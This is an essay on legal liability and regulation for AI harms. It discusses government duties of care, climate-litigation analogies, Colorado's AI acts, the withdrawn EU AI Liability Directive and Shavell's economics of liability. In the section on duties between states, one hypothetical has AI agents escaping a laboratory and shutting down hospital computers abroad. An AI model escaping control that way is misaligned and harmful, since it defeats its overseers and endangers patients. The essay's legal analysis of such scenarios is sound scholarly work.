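Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, objected when South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff with live facial recognition, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The police used the system about 50 times in 2017 and 2018 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, almost all of people who were not suspected of anything. The software immediately deleted any face it did not match.

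In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the police had acted unlawfully for three reasons. Their rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for, which breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Their data-protection assessment was inadequate. They had also breached the duty of public bodies to consider equality, because they had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. (The manufacturer would not reveal what data it had used for training.)

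The court declared the scanning unlawful but awarded no damages. A negligence claim would have failed because the cameras had not injured Bridges or cost him anything. Judicial review, the procedure he used, lets someone challenge what a public body is doing without proving a loss.

### What this means for the council

In all three cases people found a better claim than negligence. The man who missed out on housing support may not have one. If the council is in England, he can't recover money under unjust enrichment, because the council never took any from him. In Australia, people who received a Robodebt demand but never paid it had the same problem. Judicial review normally has to begin within three months and rarely leads to compensation. For misfeasance, he would have to prove that an official knew the council was acting unlawfully or didn't care whether it was.

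Unlike the Robodebt victims, he had no decision to appeal against, because he never applied. This helps him. In a 2007 case, the Court of Appeal held that Britain's child-support agency owed no duty of care to a mother who said its incompetence had cost her maintenance payments, partly because the law gave her other remedies. The council could use this argument if an official had refused an application from him. He could also cite a 1997 case in which a council had to pay the owners of a guest house because they had relied on its inspector's wrong advice that they needed expensive building work.

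Other residents could rely on *Bridges* before the chatbot harms them. If the council never checked whether the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in imperfect English, a resident might ask a judge to declare that the council had breached its equality duty.

### When a regulator fails to act

Suppose a government agency learns from a report that a company's health chatbot recommends fatal doses of a common drug. The agency has the power to order the chatbot offline, but it leaves the report in a queue for six months, and a man dies after following the advice. His family can sue the company. Whether they can also sue the agency depends partly on what kind of decision caused the delay.

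Judges have often distinguished policy decisions from operational ones. Deciding how many inspectors to hire is a policy decision because it means choosing between safety and other uses of public money. If an inspector reads a report and then loses it, the mistake is operational, and a court can judge it much as it would judge a careless clerk's mistake in a private firm. Many decisions fall in between. For example, an agency might put a report in a queue under a priority rule that it adopted because it had too few inspectors.

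American law makes a version of this distinction in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the federal government for negligence. Before then, the government was generally immune from such claims. The act keeps that immunity for "discretionary functions", even if officials abuse their discretion. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether that kind of choice involves weighing social, economic or political considerations.

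Two Supreme Court cases show how a government's duty of care might work for AI. In 1973 a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board, and the victims' families argued that regulators should never have certified the plane. The court held in 1984 that the government was immune, because deciding how thoroughly to check each manufacturer's work was a policy choice. Four years later it heard the case of Kevan Berkovitz, a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first getting test data that the rules required. The court let the claim continue, since officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

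If Congress created a licensing agency for AI, as some current bills would, the agency's immunity from lawsuits could depend on how the law worded its duties. If the law said the agency "may" test a model, choosing not to would probably leave it immune. But if the law said it "must" see the test results before issuing a licence, it could lose its immunity by issuing one without them. Even then, anyone suing the agency would have to show that a private person who did the same thing would owe them a duty under state law.

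### English law and the duty to protect

English judges now pay less attention to whether a decision is labelled "policy" and more to whether the public body caused the harm or merely failed to prevent it. In 2009 Joanna Michael rang the emergency number from her home near Cardiff and said that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. Her call reached the wrong police force, which passed it on with a lower priority than it deserved. Her former partner stabbed her to death before the police arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the police had owed her no duty of care, because they had not created the danger and a private person who knew about it would have had no duty to save her either.

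A public body may still owe a duty if it makes the danger worse, takes responsibility for someone's safety, or controls the person who does the harm. None of these exceptions fits an ordinary regulator very well. In a 1988 case from Hong Kong, people who lost their savings in a registered deposit-taking company said that the official in charge of the register should have removed it. The judges held that he owed them no duty, because he did not run the company and had never promised that it was safe. Parliament can also grant a regulator immunity. People can win damages from Britain's main financial regulator for its regulatory work only if it acted in bad faith or breached human rights.

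The family of the man with the fatal dose would therefore probably lose a case against an English regulator. They would have a better chance if he had asked the regulator about the chatbot and been told it was safe.

### *Sharma* and *Pabai*

No court appears to have decided whether a government owes people a duty of care to regulate AI. The closest comparison is climate change, because in both cases private companies and individuals cause most of the harm, governments can limit it, and officials have known about the danger for years.

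Anjali Sharma and seven other young Australians sued their environment minister over plans to extend a coal mine. Bromberg (2021) held in *Sharma v Minister for the Environment* that the minister owed Australian children a duty of care when deciding whether to approve the coal's extraction. Three appeal judges overturned this in 2022. According to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Sharma appeal decision*, the main reasons included "core government policy considerations" and a conflict with the statute governing her decision.

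The judges gave different reasons for rejecting the duty. *The Federal Court Appeal in Sharma*, by Maddocks, explains that Chief Justice Allsop considered the minister's duty to the children political, not legal. Justice Beach thought a court could deal with policy questions when deciding whether the minister had been careless. He rejected the duty mainly because the relationship between the minister and the children was too distant and the number of possible claimants had no clear limit.

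Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai come from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea. They argued that the Australian government owed the islanders a duty to protect them from climate change and had breached it by setting weak targets for cutting emissions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney accepted much of their evidence. He found that climate change was ravaging the islands, and that the government had paid "scant if any regard" to the best available science when it set three of its targets. They still lost, for four reasons:

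- Emissions targets are a matter of core policy, and Wigney was bound by earlier decisions that courts have no proper criterion for judging whether such policies are reasonable.
- Even if there were a duty, the government could consider the economy and politics as well as the science.
- Australia's extra emissions had raised the world's temperature by an almost immeasurable amount, so the islanders could not prove that the weak targets had materially contributed to their losses.
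- They were claiming mainly for the loss of their traditional way of life, which Australian negligence law does not compensate.

They also complained that the government had been too slow to help pay for sea walls. Wigney treated this as core policy too, since it depended on how Australia divides responsibilities and money between levels of government. He also found that the government had not been careless about the sea walls.

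Wigney wrote that people in the islanders' position could only protest and, in the end, turn to "the ballot box". But a few thousand islanders have little electoral influence in a country of 27 million people.

The islanders appealed. In the *Appellants' Submissions* (2026), their lawyers argue that Wigney should not have rejected the duty before he looked at what the government had done. They say a government might breach a duty to protect the islanders through something as ordinary as failing to put up a shelter from the sun and rain at a government building, which has little to do with high policy. They would let judges give governments a lot of freedom at the breach stage and accept that many claims would then fail. On causation, they rely on the steelworker who breathed in dust and argue that every tonne of emissions contributes to the harm. The islanders' solicitors, Phi Finney McDonald,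 announced a hearing for late July 2026. The Australian Climate Case's campaign page, *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, updated on 2 December, still describes the appeal as under way.

Some of the islanders' difficulties would be smaller in an AI case. One country's emissions are a small part of a global total, whereas a single model that a regulator should have blocked might cause a disaster by itself. The victims would often have injuries that courts already compensate. But a claim that the government should have passed a stricter AI law would still face the rule about core policy.

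Public law may again offer more than a duty of care claim. Bulling (2026), in *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)*, reports that in October 2026 Australia's High Court ruled for local campaigners in a dispute about a coal mine. The case was about what officials must consider before they approve a mine, so the campaigners did not have to establish a duty of care.

### *Urgenda* and positive obligations

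Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, had more success. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions faster, relying on the duty of care in Dutch civil law. The appeal court and then the Supreme Court upheld the order on human rights grounds instead. *The State of the Netherlands v. Urgenda (Neth. Sup. Ct.)* (2020) explains that the government had a "positive obligation" under the European Convention to take measures against climate change, and had to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

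A positive obligation requires a government to protect people's rights, including from private individuals and companies, in addition to respecting those rights itself. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) that authorities must take reasonable steps to protect an identified person if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life. The court also requires governments to regulate dangerous activities. In 2004 it found that Turkey had violated the right to life of people killed by a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, because officials had done too little after experts warned them about the gas two years earlier. In 2024 it found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change.

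A government's obligation to protect people can apply online. Somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. The police couldn't identify the person because Finnish law did not let them make the internet provider reveal the name. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2008 that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. A victim of an AI-generated sexual image could make a similar argument against a government that had no effective law against making such images.

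So far, the main human-rights rulings on AI and automated systems, including *Bridges*, concern governments' own use of them. A Dutch court struck down a welfare-fraud detection system in 2020, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in 2023 for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. No court appears to have held a government responsible under the European Convention on Human Rights for failing to protect someone from a private company's AI. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, calls on governments to address risks from private companies but doesn't give individuals a right to sue. The UN's committee on children's rights said in non-binding guidance in 2021 that governments must protect children from harm by businesses online.

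In Britain, a person can enforce these rights against a public body in an ordinary court. Joanna Michael's family lost their negligence claim, but the Supreme Court let their human-rights claim go to trial. The family in the chatbot example might also bring a human-rights claim. They would probably rely on the duty to regulate dangerous activities, because the agency had never heard of the man who died. Americans have no equivalent right. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the constitution did not require a county to protect a four-year-old boy from his violent father, even though its social workers had known about the abuse.

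### Duties between states

Governments also owe duties to each other. Under international law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states, an obligation known as due diligence. In an arbitration that ended in 1941, Canada had to pay the United States because fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms across the border.

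The International Court of Justice applied the same obligation to climate change in an advisory opinion in July 2025, eight days after Wigney's judgment. The court said states must regulate private companies' emissions, and a state that fails to may be acting unlawfully. The opinion is not binding, and a state seeking compensation would still have to prove causation.

Suppose AI agents escape from a laboratory in one country and shut down hospital computers in another. The first country might be responsible under the principle of due diligence if it had known that agents kept escaping and had done nothing, though it is not automatically responsible for what a private laboratory did. No international court appears to have applied due diligence to AI, and governments disagree about whether it binds them even for ordinary hacking. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly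 let others use their territory for cyberattacks, but described this as a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to make it a specific rule of customary law.

The duty would also do little to help an injured patient, because it is owed to her country rather than to her. Her government would have to bring the claim, and it might not do so for fear of offending an ally.

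### Power and dependence

The moral case for a duty does not depend on these rules. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities to those who are especially vulnerable to their actions and choices. Few people are as vulnerable to anyone as benefit claimants are to the state, because they can't go to another provider, and the state holds the records, writes the rules and can take money from their bank accounts. Murphy described this imbalance as a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and the people it pursued.

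The argument also applies to regulation, though less directly. A government decides which risks AI companies may impose on everybody else. It can demand to see a company's test results, which an ordinary person can't. It also forbids people to protect themselves by, for example, breaking into a data centre and switching off a model they fear, so it has a reason to provide some protection in return.

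But everyone depends on the state in this way, so the duty seems to be owed to the public as a whole. This is roughly what Allsop meant by a political duty. The duty becomes more personal when officials learn of a specific danger to particular people, as they did in the Michael case.

Another difficulty is that taxpayers, including other victims, would pay the damages if a regulator were liable, whereas a company's damages come from those who profited from the risk. Liability could also make a regulator too cautious. If it has to pay for letting a dangerous medical AI through but not for blocking one that would have saved lives, it will tend to block too many. The argument from power and dependence is therefore stronger for systems like Robodebt, where the government caused the harm itself and kept the money.

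### Would courts be making policy?

Wigney's main worry, a reasonable one, was that judges would have to decide questions that belong to elected politicians. To decide whether a government should have banned open-weight models, a judge would have to weigh the danger of misuse against the benefits to researchers and small companies, and perhaps consider what China would do. She would hear only the evidence that each side's lawyers chose to present, and voters could not remove her if she got it wrong.

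The islanders' lawyers would answer that she could accept that the duty exists and then defer to the government on whether it was breached. The government would be protected from losing, but it would still have to defend itself at a long trial and explain what it had done. Wigney's findings about the three targets might never have come out if he had dismissed the case at the start.

Courts can often find a standard that the government has already accepted. In *Urgenda*, the 25% target was the bottom of a range that the Dutch government had itself recognised as necessary for developed countries, and the judges let the government choose how to reach it. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* notes that the country's climate act and national climate agreement were already under way before the final ruling, and that the ruling added to the pressure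 to carry them out. Similarly, in *Berkovitz*, the vaccine regulators were accused of breaking a rule that was already in force.

AI has no equivalent of the 25% figure, and governments have not agreed on how much risk from a model is too much. A court could still enforce a specific promise, such as a statutory deadline for acting on reports of serious incidents. It could also ask why an agency with the power to take a chatbot offline had left a warning about fatal doses unread for six months. The judge would not have to design an AI policy in either case, but if the agency replied that it had only four inspectors, she would again have to consider how much money it should have had.

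## Can one law combine risk tiers with a duty of care?

One law can combine risk tiers with a duty of care, as Colorado's 2024 AI act did. The act covered a class of high-risk AI systems and imposed a duty of care on the companies behind them. The state replaced the act two years later, before it had applied to anyone.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in making one. Such decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful treatment or effects that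 disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. (Colorado's "developers" include companies that substantially modify a system, so the term covers many integrators.)

The act also contained a list of fixed requirements. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's training data, limitations and testing. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to let people appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. A company that met the requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The drafting was slightly circular, because a company had to comply with the whole section to earn the presumption, including the duty of reasonable care itself. A court would presumably have looked only at the other requirements when deciding whether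 the presumption applied.

Suppose a property company uses software to score prospective tenants. The company completes every assessment and finds nothing wrong, but the software rejects far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. If the state attorney general sued, the court would start by presuming that the company had been careful. The attorney general could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the company had ignored a year of complaints.

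A company that had broken the act also had a defence if it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then fixed it. It had to prove that it otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, although it described the duty as one to protect consumers. A rejected tenant could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the company could not use the presumption or the defence against her. The duty would not have helped the two residents who used the council's chatbot, because the chatbot's answers were wrong but not discriminatory.

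### Why the act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but wrote to legislators about his reservations. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes his concern that it might harm an important industry and that a patchwork of state laws could discourage innovation and competition. He was willing to sign because the act would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

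The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the act's definition of AI could cover all software. It also objected to the right of appeal, arguing that people would not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them and so could appeal any decision they disliked. Those appeals could be expensive, but a person who can't see how the software works has little other way to find out whether it discriminated. In a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), business groups told Polis that the legislature had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed.

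Polis also objected that the act departed from ordinary discrimination law by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", as Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports. He overstated the difference, because American employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since a 1971 Supreme Court case. The duty also required only reasonable care, so a careful company would not have breached it merely because its software produced a discriminatory result.

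Some consumer advocates thought the act was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement provisions were feeble and its exemption for small businesses too broad. He still considered it about as good as he could have hoped for.

In 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed the act to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the act on constitutional grounds of free speech and equal protection. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, and that the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. According to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April.

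Colorado Governor Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### What went and what remains

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) compares with the earlier act as follows:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None |
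| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Most deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | None |
| Information for deployers | Uses, limitations, data and testing | Uses, limitations, data and updates |
| Notice that software will influence a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Reasons, the AI's part and the data used | The software's part, within 30 days; more detail on request |
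| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Protection for companies | Presumption of care, and a defence for fixing violations | Usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |
| Right to sue under the act | No | No |

Colorado's new act drops the duty of care and no longer uses the term "high-risk", but it still applies to a class of systems defined by their use. This class is very like a tier.

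It is unclear whether the new act covers more systems than the 2024 act. The 2024 act covered output that could alter a decision, whereas the new one covers output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law firm Goodwin thinks the new test may catch more systems (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), but requiring an actual effect could make it narrower. The new act also drops an exemption for banks, but it exempts many health-care decisions and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms.

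The requirements apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. The attorney general must write detailed rules by the same date. Companies can face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami.

### Contracts that shift the blame

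The 2026 act also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, according to how far each was responsible, when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that software influenced. A contract is void if it makes one company pay damages for discrimination that resulted from the other's conduct.

Suppose a group of job applicants wins $1 million over biased hiring software, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the employer. The developer's standard contract says that customers must reimburse it for every legal claim. The employer can ignore that clause, so the developer has to pay its $600,000 share itself.

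The result changes if the developer sold the software only for ranking applicants and the employer used it to choose whom to dismiss. The act does not make a developer liable for a use it neither intended nor agreed to. The developer can also keep its reimbursement clause for such a use if it gave the employer the required information. Either company may still buy insurance.

Goodwin describes the act as ruling out joint and several liability, but the text only avoids creating such liability where existing law does not already permit it. The act's ban on shifting blame covers only discrimination. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, the developer and the integrator can still agree that one of them will pay for everything.

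Goodwin argues that companies may do much of the testing that the legislature stopped requiring, because they can't pass the cost of their own discrimination to someone else. That seems likely for a company that expects lawsuits. But a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software treated other applicants. An impact assessment under the 2024 act might have revealed a pattern of discrimination before anyone sued.

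In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC similarly criticises the removal of the duty of care, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objects that individuals can't sue companies for violating their rights under the new act, though they couldn't under the old one either. EPIC notes that Polis had supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation.

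Colorado's law is poor evidence about whether the combination works, because nobody ever had to comply with it. Its history does show how hard it is to keep such a law on the books when most of the costs fall on identifiable companies and the benefits go to people who may never learn that software harmed them.

### The EU's attempt to connect two laws

The European Union put its risk tiers in the AI Act and planned to connect them to compensation through a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022. The European Commission defined "duty of care" in the proposal but created no new duties. Courts would have taken the duties from the AI Act, other EU laws and national law. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a company had breached one and that the breach had caused harm.

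Suppose a hospital's software decides by itself which emergency patients see a doctor first. It places a woman with chest pain near the back of the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. She suspects that the provider trained the software mostly on men's records. Her claim would have gone like this:

1. She shows that her claim is plausible and asks the court to order the provider to disclose its training records. The court can order as much disclosure as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
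2. If the provider disobeys, the court presumes that it breached the duty the records would have helped to prove.
3. Once she has established a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data, she shows that it was reasonably likely to have influenced her place in the queue.
4. The court presumes that the breach did influence it. She still has to prove that waiting longer caused her injury.
5. The provider can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that software trained on balanced data would have put her in the same place.

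A provider of a high-risk system could face the presumption about causation only if it breached the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy or security, or failed to correct or withdraw a faulty system. A hospital using the system could face the presumption if it ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data. Failing to file a document would not count, because it would not have influenced the software's output.

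The tiers affected how much help a claimant received. If a system was not high-risk, the court could presume causation only if proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant. If it was high-risk, the provider could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

The proposal had a large gap because one of its explanatory recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. If a nurse had ordered the queue after reading the software's recommendation, the directive might not have helped the woman. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this exclusion because people often follow such recommendations without examining them properly, but adds that courts could have interpreted it narrowly. The exclusion might even have applied to the woman who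 halved her insulin, since she chose to follow the chatbot's advice.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Several governments had resisted the proposal. According to Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, France led the opposition and doubted that the directive was needed alongside national liability laws. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit. Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for new rules. The proposal was already in trouble when US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation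 at a summit in Paris on the day of the announcement, though the timing led some people to suspect American pressure.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the directive would not have produced uniform rules because countries would have implemented it differently. Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, also reports her view that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing more laws. Her first argument is a weak defence of withdrawal, because withdrawal leaves 27 national systems without even a common minimum. Her second is more reasonable, since a court can't presume anything from a breach of rules that don't yet apply.

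Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the proposal, wanted to continue, but the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). A study that Parliament published in July 2025 criticised the withdrawal but judged the original proposal worse than no legislation, and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems instead (MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study*, 2025). Parliament later decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

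Claims that depend on a company's fault have therefore gone back to national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The new Product Liability Directive contains similar presumptions, but it offers little to a job applicant rejected by biased software, or to someone suing a deployer that used good software carelessly. Nannini reports that Voss and fellow MEP Brando Benifei complained that negotiators had removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AI Liability Directive would supply them.

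The directive would have filled only part of this gap. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out that the directive left the meaning of fault, causation and damage to national law. If a medical system made a harmful mistake and nobody could identify a careless person, a presumption about causation would not have helped the patient.

### When breaking a rule proves carelessness

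Courts can connect regulation to negligence without a special directive. Under German law, for example, a person who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others must pay for the resulting harm, which can include pure economic loss. German judges will have to decide which parts of the AI Act count as protective laws of this kind.

Many American states have a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute without an excuse is itself a breach of the duty of care. Cardozo, the judge in the Buick case, applied it in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). William Martin was driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required, and he died in a collision with a car. Cardozo held that jurors could not find it reasonable to drive without the lights, but still had to decide whether their absence had contributed to the crash. Other states treat a violation only as evidence of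 carelessness, as English courts generally do.

The harm must also be of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The sheep's owner sued and lost because the pens were meant to prevent disease. Similarly, if an AI system injured someone, the company's failure to register it in a database would do little to support their claim.

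This doctrine helps the injured person most, because she does not have to persuade a jury that an unfamiliar precaution was reasonable. But the rule has to be fairly precise. A statute that only requires a company to "use reasonable care" leaves the jury with the same question it would have faced without the statute. A tier is more useful if it sets specific requirements, such as keeping logs or stopping use of a system after a serious fault.

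If the rule is too weak, companies will rarely break it. Claimants will then have to prove ordinary negligence, but they will be no worse off than without the rule. A badly chosen rule is more dangerous for companies, which might have to pay for breaking a requirement that has little to do with safety. Legislatures can avoid this by barring claimants from relying on the statute. Colorado's 2024 act probably did so with a provision that it could not be the basis for a private claim under "any other law".

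### When compliance is a defence

American courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum. A company can show the jury that it complied, but the jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. Colorado's 2026 act follows this approach by stating that compliance does not excuse a company from any other law.

A legislature can go further and make compliance a complete defence. In 1995 Michigan barred most lawsuits over the safety of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, unless the manufacturer had obtained approval through fraud or bribery. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug increased the risk of heart attacks. Patients in other states could sue Merck, but the Michigan law prevented most patients there from doing so. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

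In cases about medical devices, the Supreme Court has distinguished between those that passed the FDA's most rigorous review and those that reached the market by a faster route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The court held that he could not sue over the design, because the FDA had approved the catheter after the rigorous review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker that took the faster route, in which the FDA mainly checked whether a device was equivalent to an older one. The rigorous review took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, and the faster one took 20.

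Most providers of high-risk AI under the EU Act assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company might spend even 20 hours reviewing them. If that assessment gave a complete defence, a company could block lawsuits by approving its own system. The danger would be greater for systems outside the high-risk class. If the council's chatbot was not high-risk, the integrator could satisfy the Act largely by telling residents that they were talking to a machine, and a complete defence would defeat the woman's claim over the insulin advice.

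Companies that comply gain from such a defence because they can predict their costs. The public may gain too if companies would otherwise withhold a useful product. But people injured by a danger that the regulator missed lose their only claim, and companies have less reason to look beyond what the rules list, as with Ofcom's codes. A partial defence is less risky. Colorado's presumption would have let the attorney general present evidence that a compliant company had still been careless. Some states let people injured by an FDA-approved drug claim ordinary damages but not punitive damages.

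### Safe harbours based on standards and audits

A safe harbour can reward a company for doing more than the law requires, such as following a voluntary standard or passing an audit. Ohio has had such a safe harbour for cybersecurity since 2018. If hackers steal customers' data, a business that had followed a recognised security framework has a defence to claims that its security was inadequate.

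Colorado's defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations also gave a reason to test to developers that might otherwise have avoided it for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But the defence did not apply to lawsuits by injured people, so a developer worried about those might still have preferred not to test.

A safe harbour does little for the public unless its conditions make people safer. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. That information helps a doctor who can act on it, but it might not help one like Selbst's, who could not tell when the software was wrong. If she was not careless and the developer was immune, her patient's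 family would have nobody to sue.

Standards also tend to favour large companies, which can afford to help write them and to pay for certification. A small integrator may lack the certificate even if its product is safer. A management standard such as ISO 42001, which Colorado's 2024 act named, mainly covers how a company organises its work, so a company can follow it and still sell a dangerous model.

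An audit can fail for similar reasons. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that sold breast implants around the world. PIP had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. French regulators discovered this in 2010, and the firm soon went bankrupt. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an inspector in this role has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, though it must act if it has evidence of a problem. The German patient who brought the case lost, but a French appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

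PIP's certificate did not stop anyone from suing PIP. If an audit did protect an AI company from lawsuits, an injured person might have a claim only against the auditor, and she would first have to show that the auditor owed her a duty of care.

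## Which approach prevents and repairs harm better?

A law that combines tiers with a duty of care makes most sense if each does something the other can't. This table compares the duty of care made by courts with risk tiers:

| | Court-made duty of care | Risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone suffers a kind of harm that courts compensate | A system or model falls into a class |
| Beneficiary | The injured person | The public |
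| Timing | After the harm, often by several years | Mostly before release and during use |
| Who fills in the content | Judges and juries, one case at a time | Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies |
| Remedy | Usually money for the injured person | Orders, fines and removal from the market |
| Response to new technology | Applies at once, but nobody knows exactly what it requires | Clear once someone has written the rule, and silent until then |

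A statutory duty of care is as open-ended as the court-made one, but a regulator can enforce it before anyone gets hurt.

The timing row slightly understates how much courts help prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, so the possibility of a lawsuit can make a product safer before anyone files one. How strong that reason is depends on the company and the kind of harm.

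### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the standard way of choosing between liability and safety regulation in two papers that journals published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** If companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
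- **Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weaker if it could cause more harm than it could pay for.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, or each may have lost too little to bother suing.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too.

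The last factor is easy to underestimate. Suppose 10,000 AI products are on the market and 50 of them injure someone each year. Checking every product at $5,000 each would cost a regulator $50 million, while 50 lawsuits at $400,000 each would cost $20 million. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell also expects courts generally to examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do, because they examine it less often.

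The saving disappears if one product injures thousands of people. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) argues that American courts responded to mass claims by becoming "little regulatory agencies", that they do this job badly, and that this is a reason to set up real agencies.

### Why using both is often best

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns most of this into mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, which would cause harm *h*. The best choice for society keeps the total of care and expected harm as low as possible:

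x + p(x) × h

A company that faces liability looks at a different total. If *q* is the chance that somebody sues and *y* is everything the company owns, it minimises:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

The damages a company expects to pay equal the harm it causes if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise, the company takes too little care.

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but not how dangerous each one is, so it sets one standard for all of them. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones spend too little. Risk tiers have the same problem to the extent that they apply the same obligations to every system in a class.

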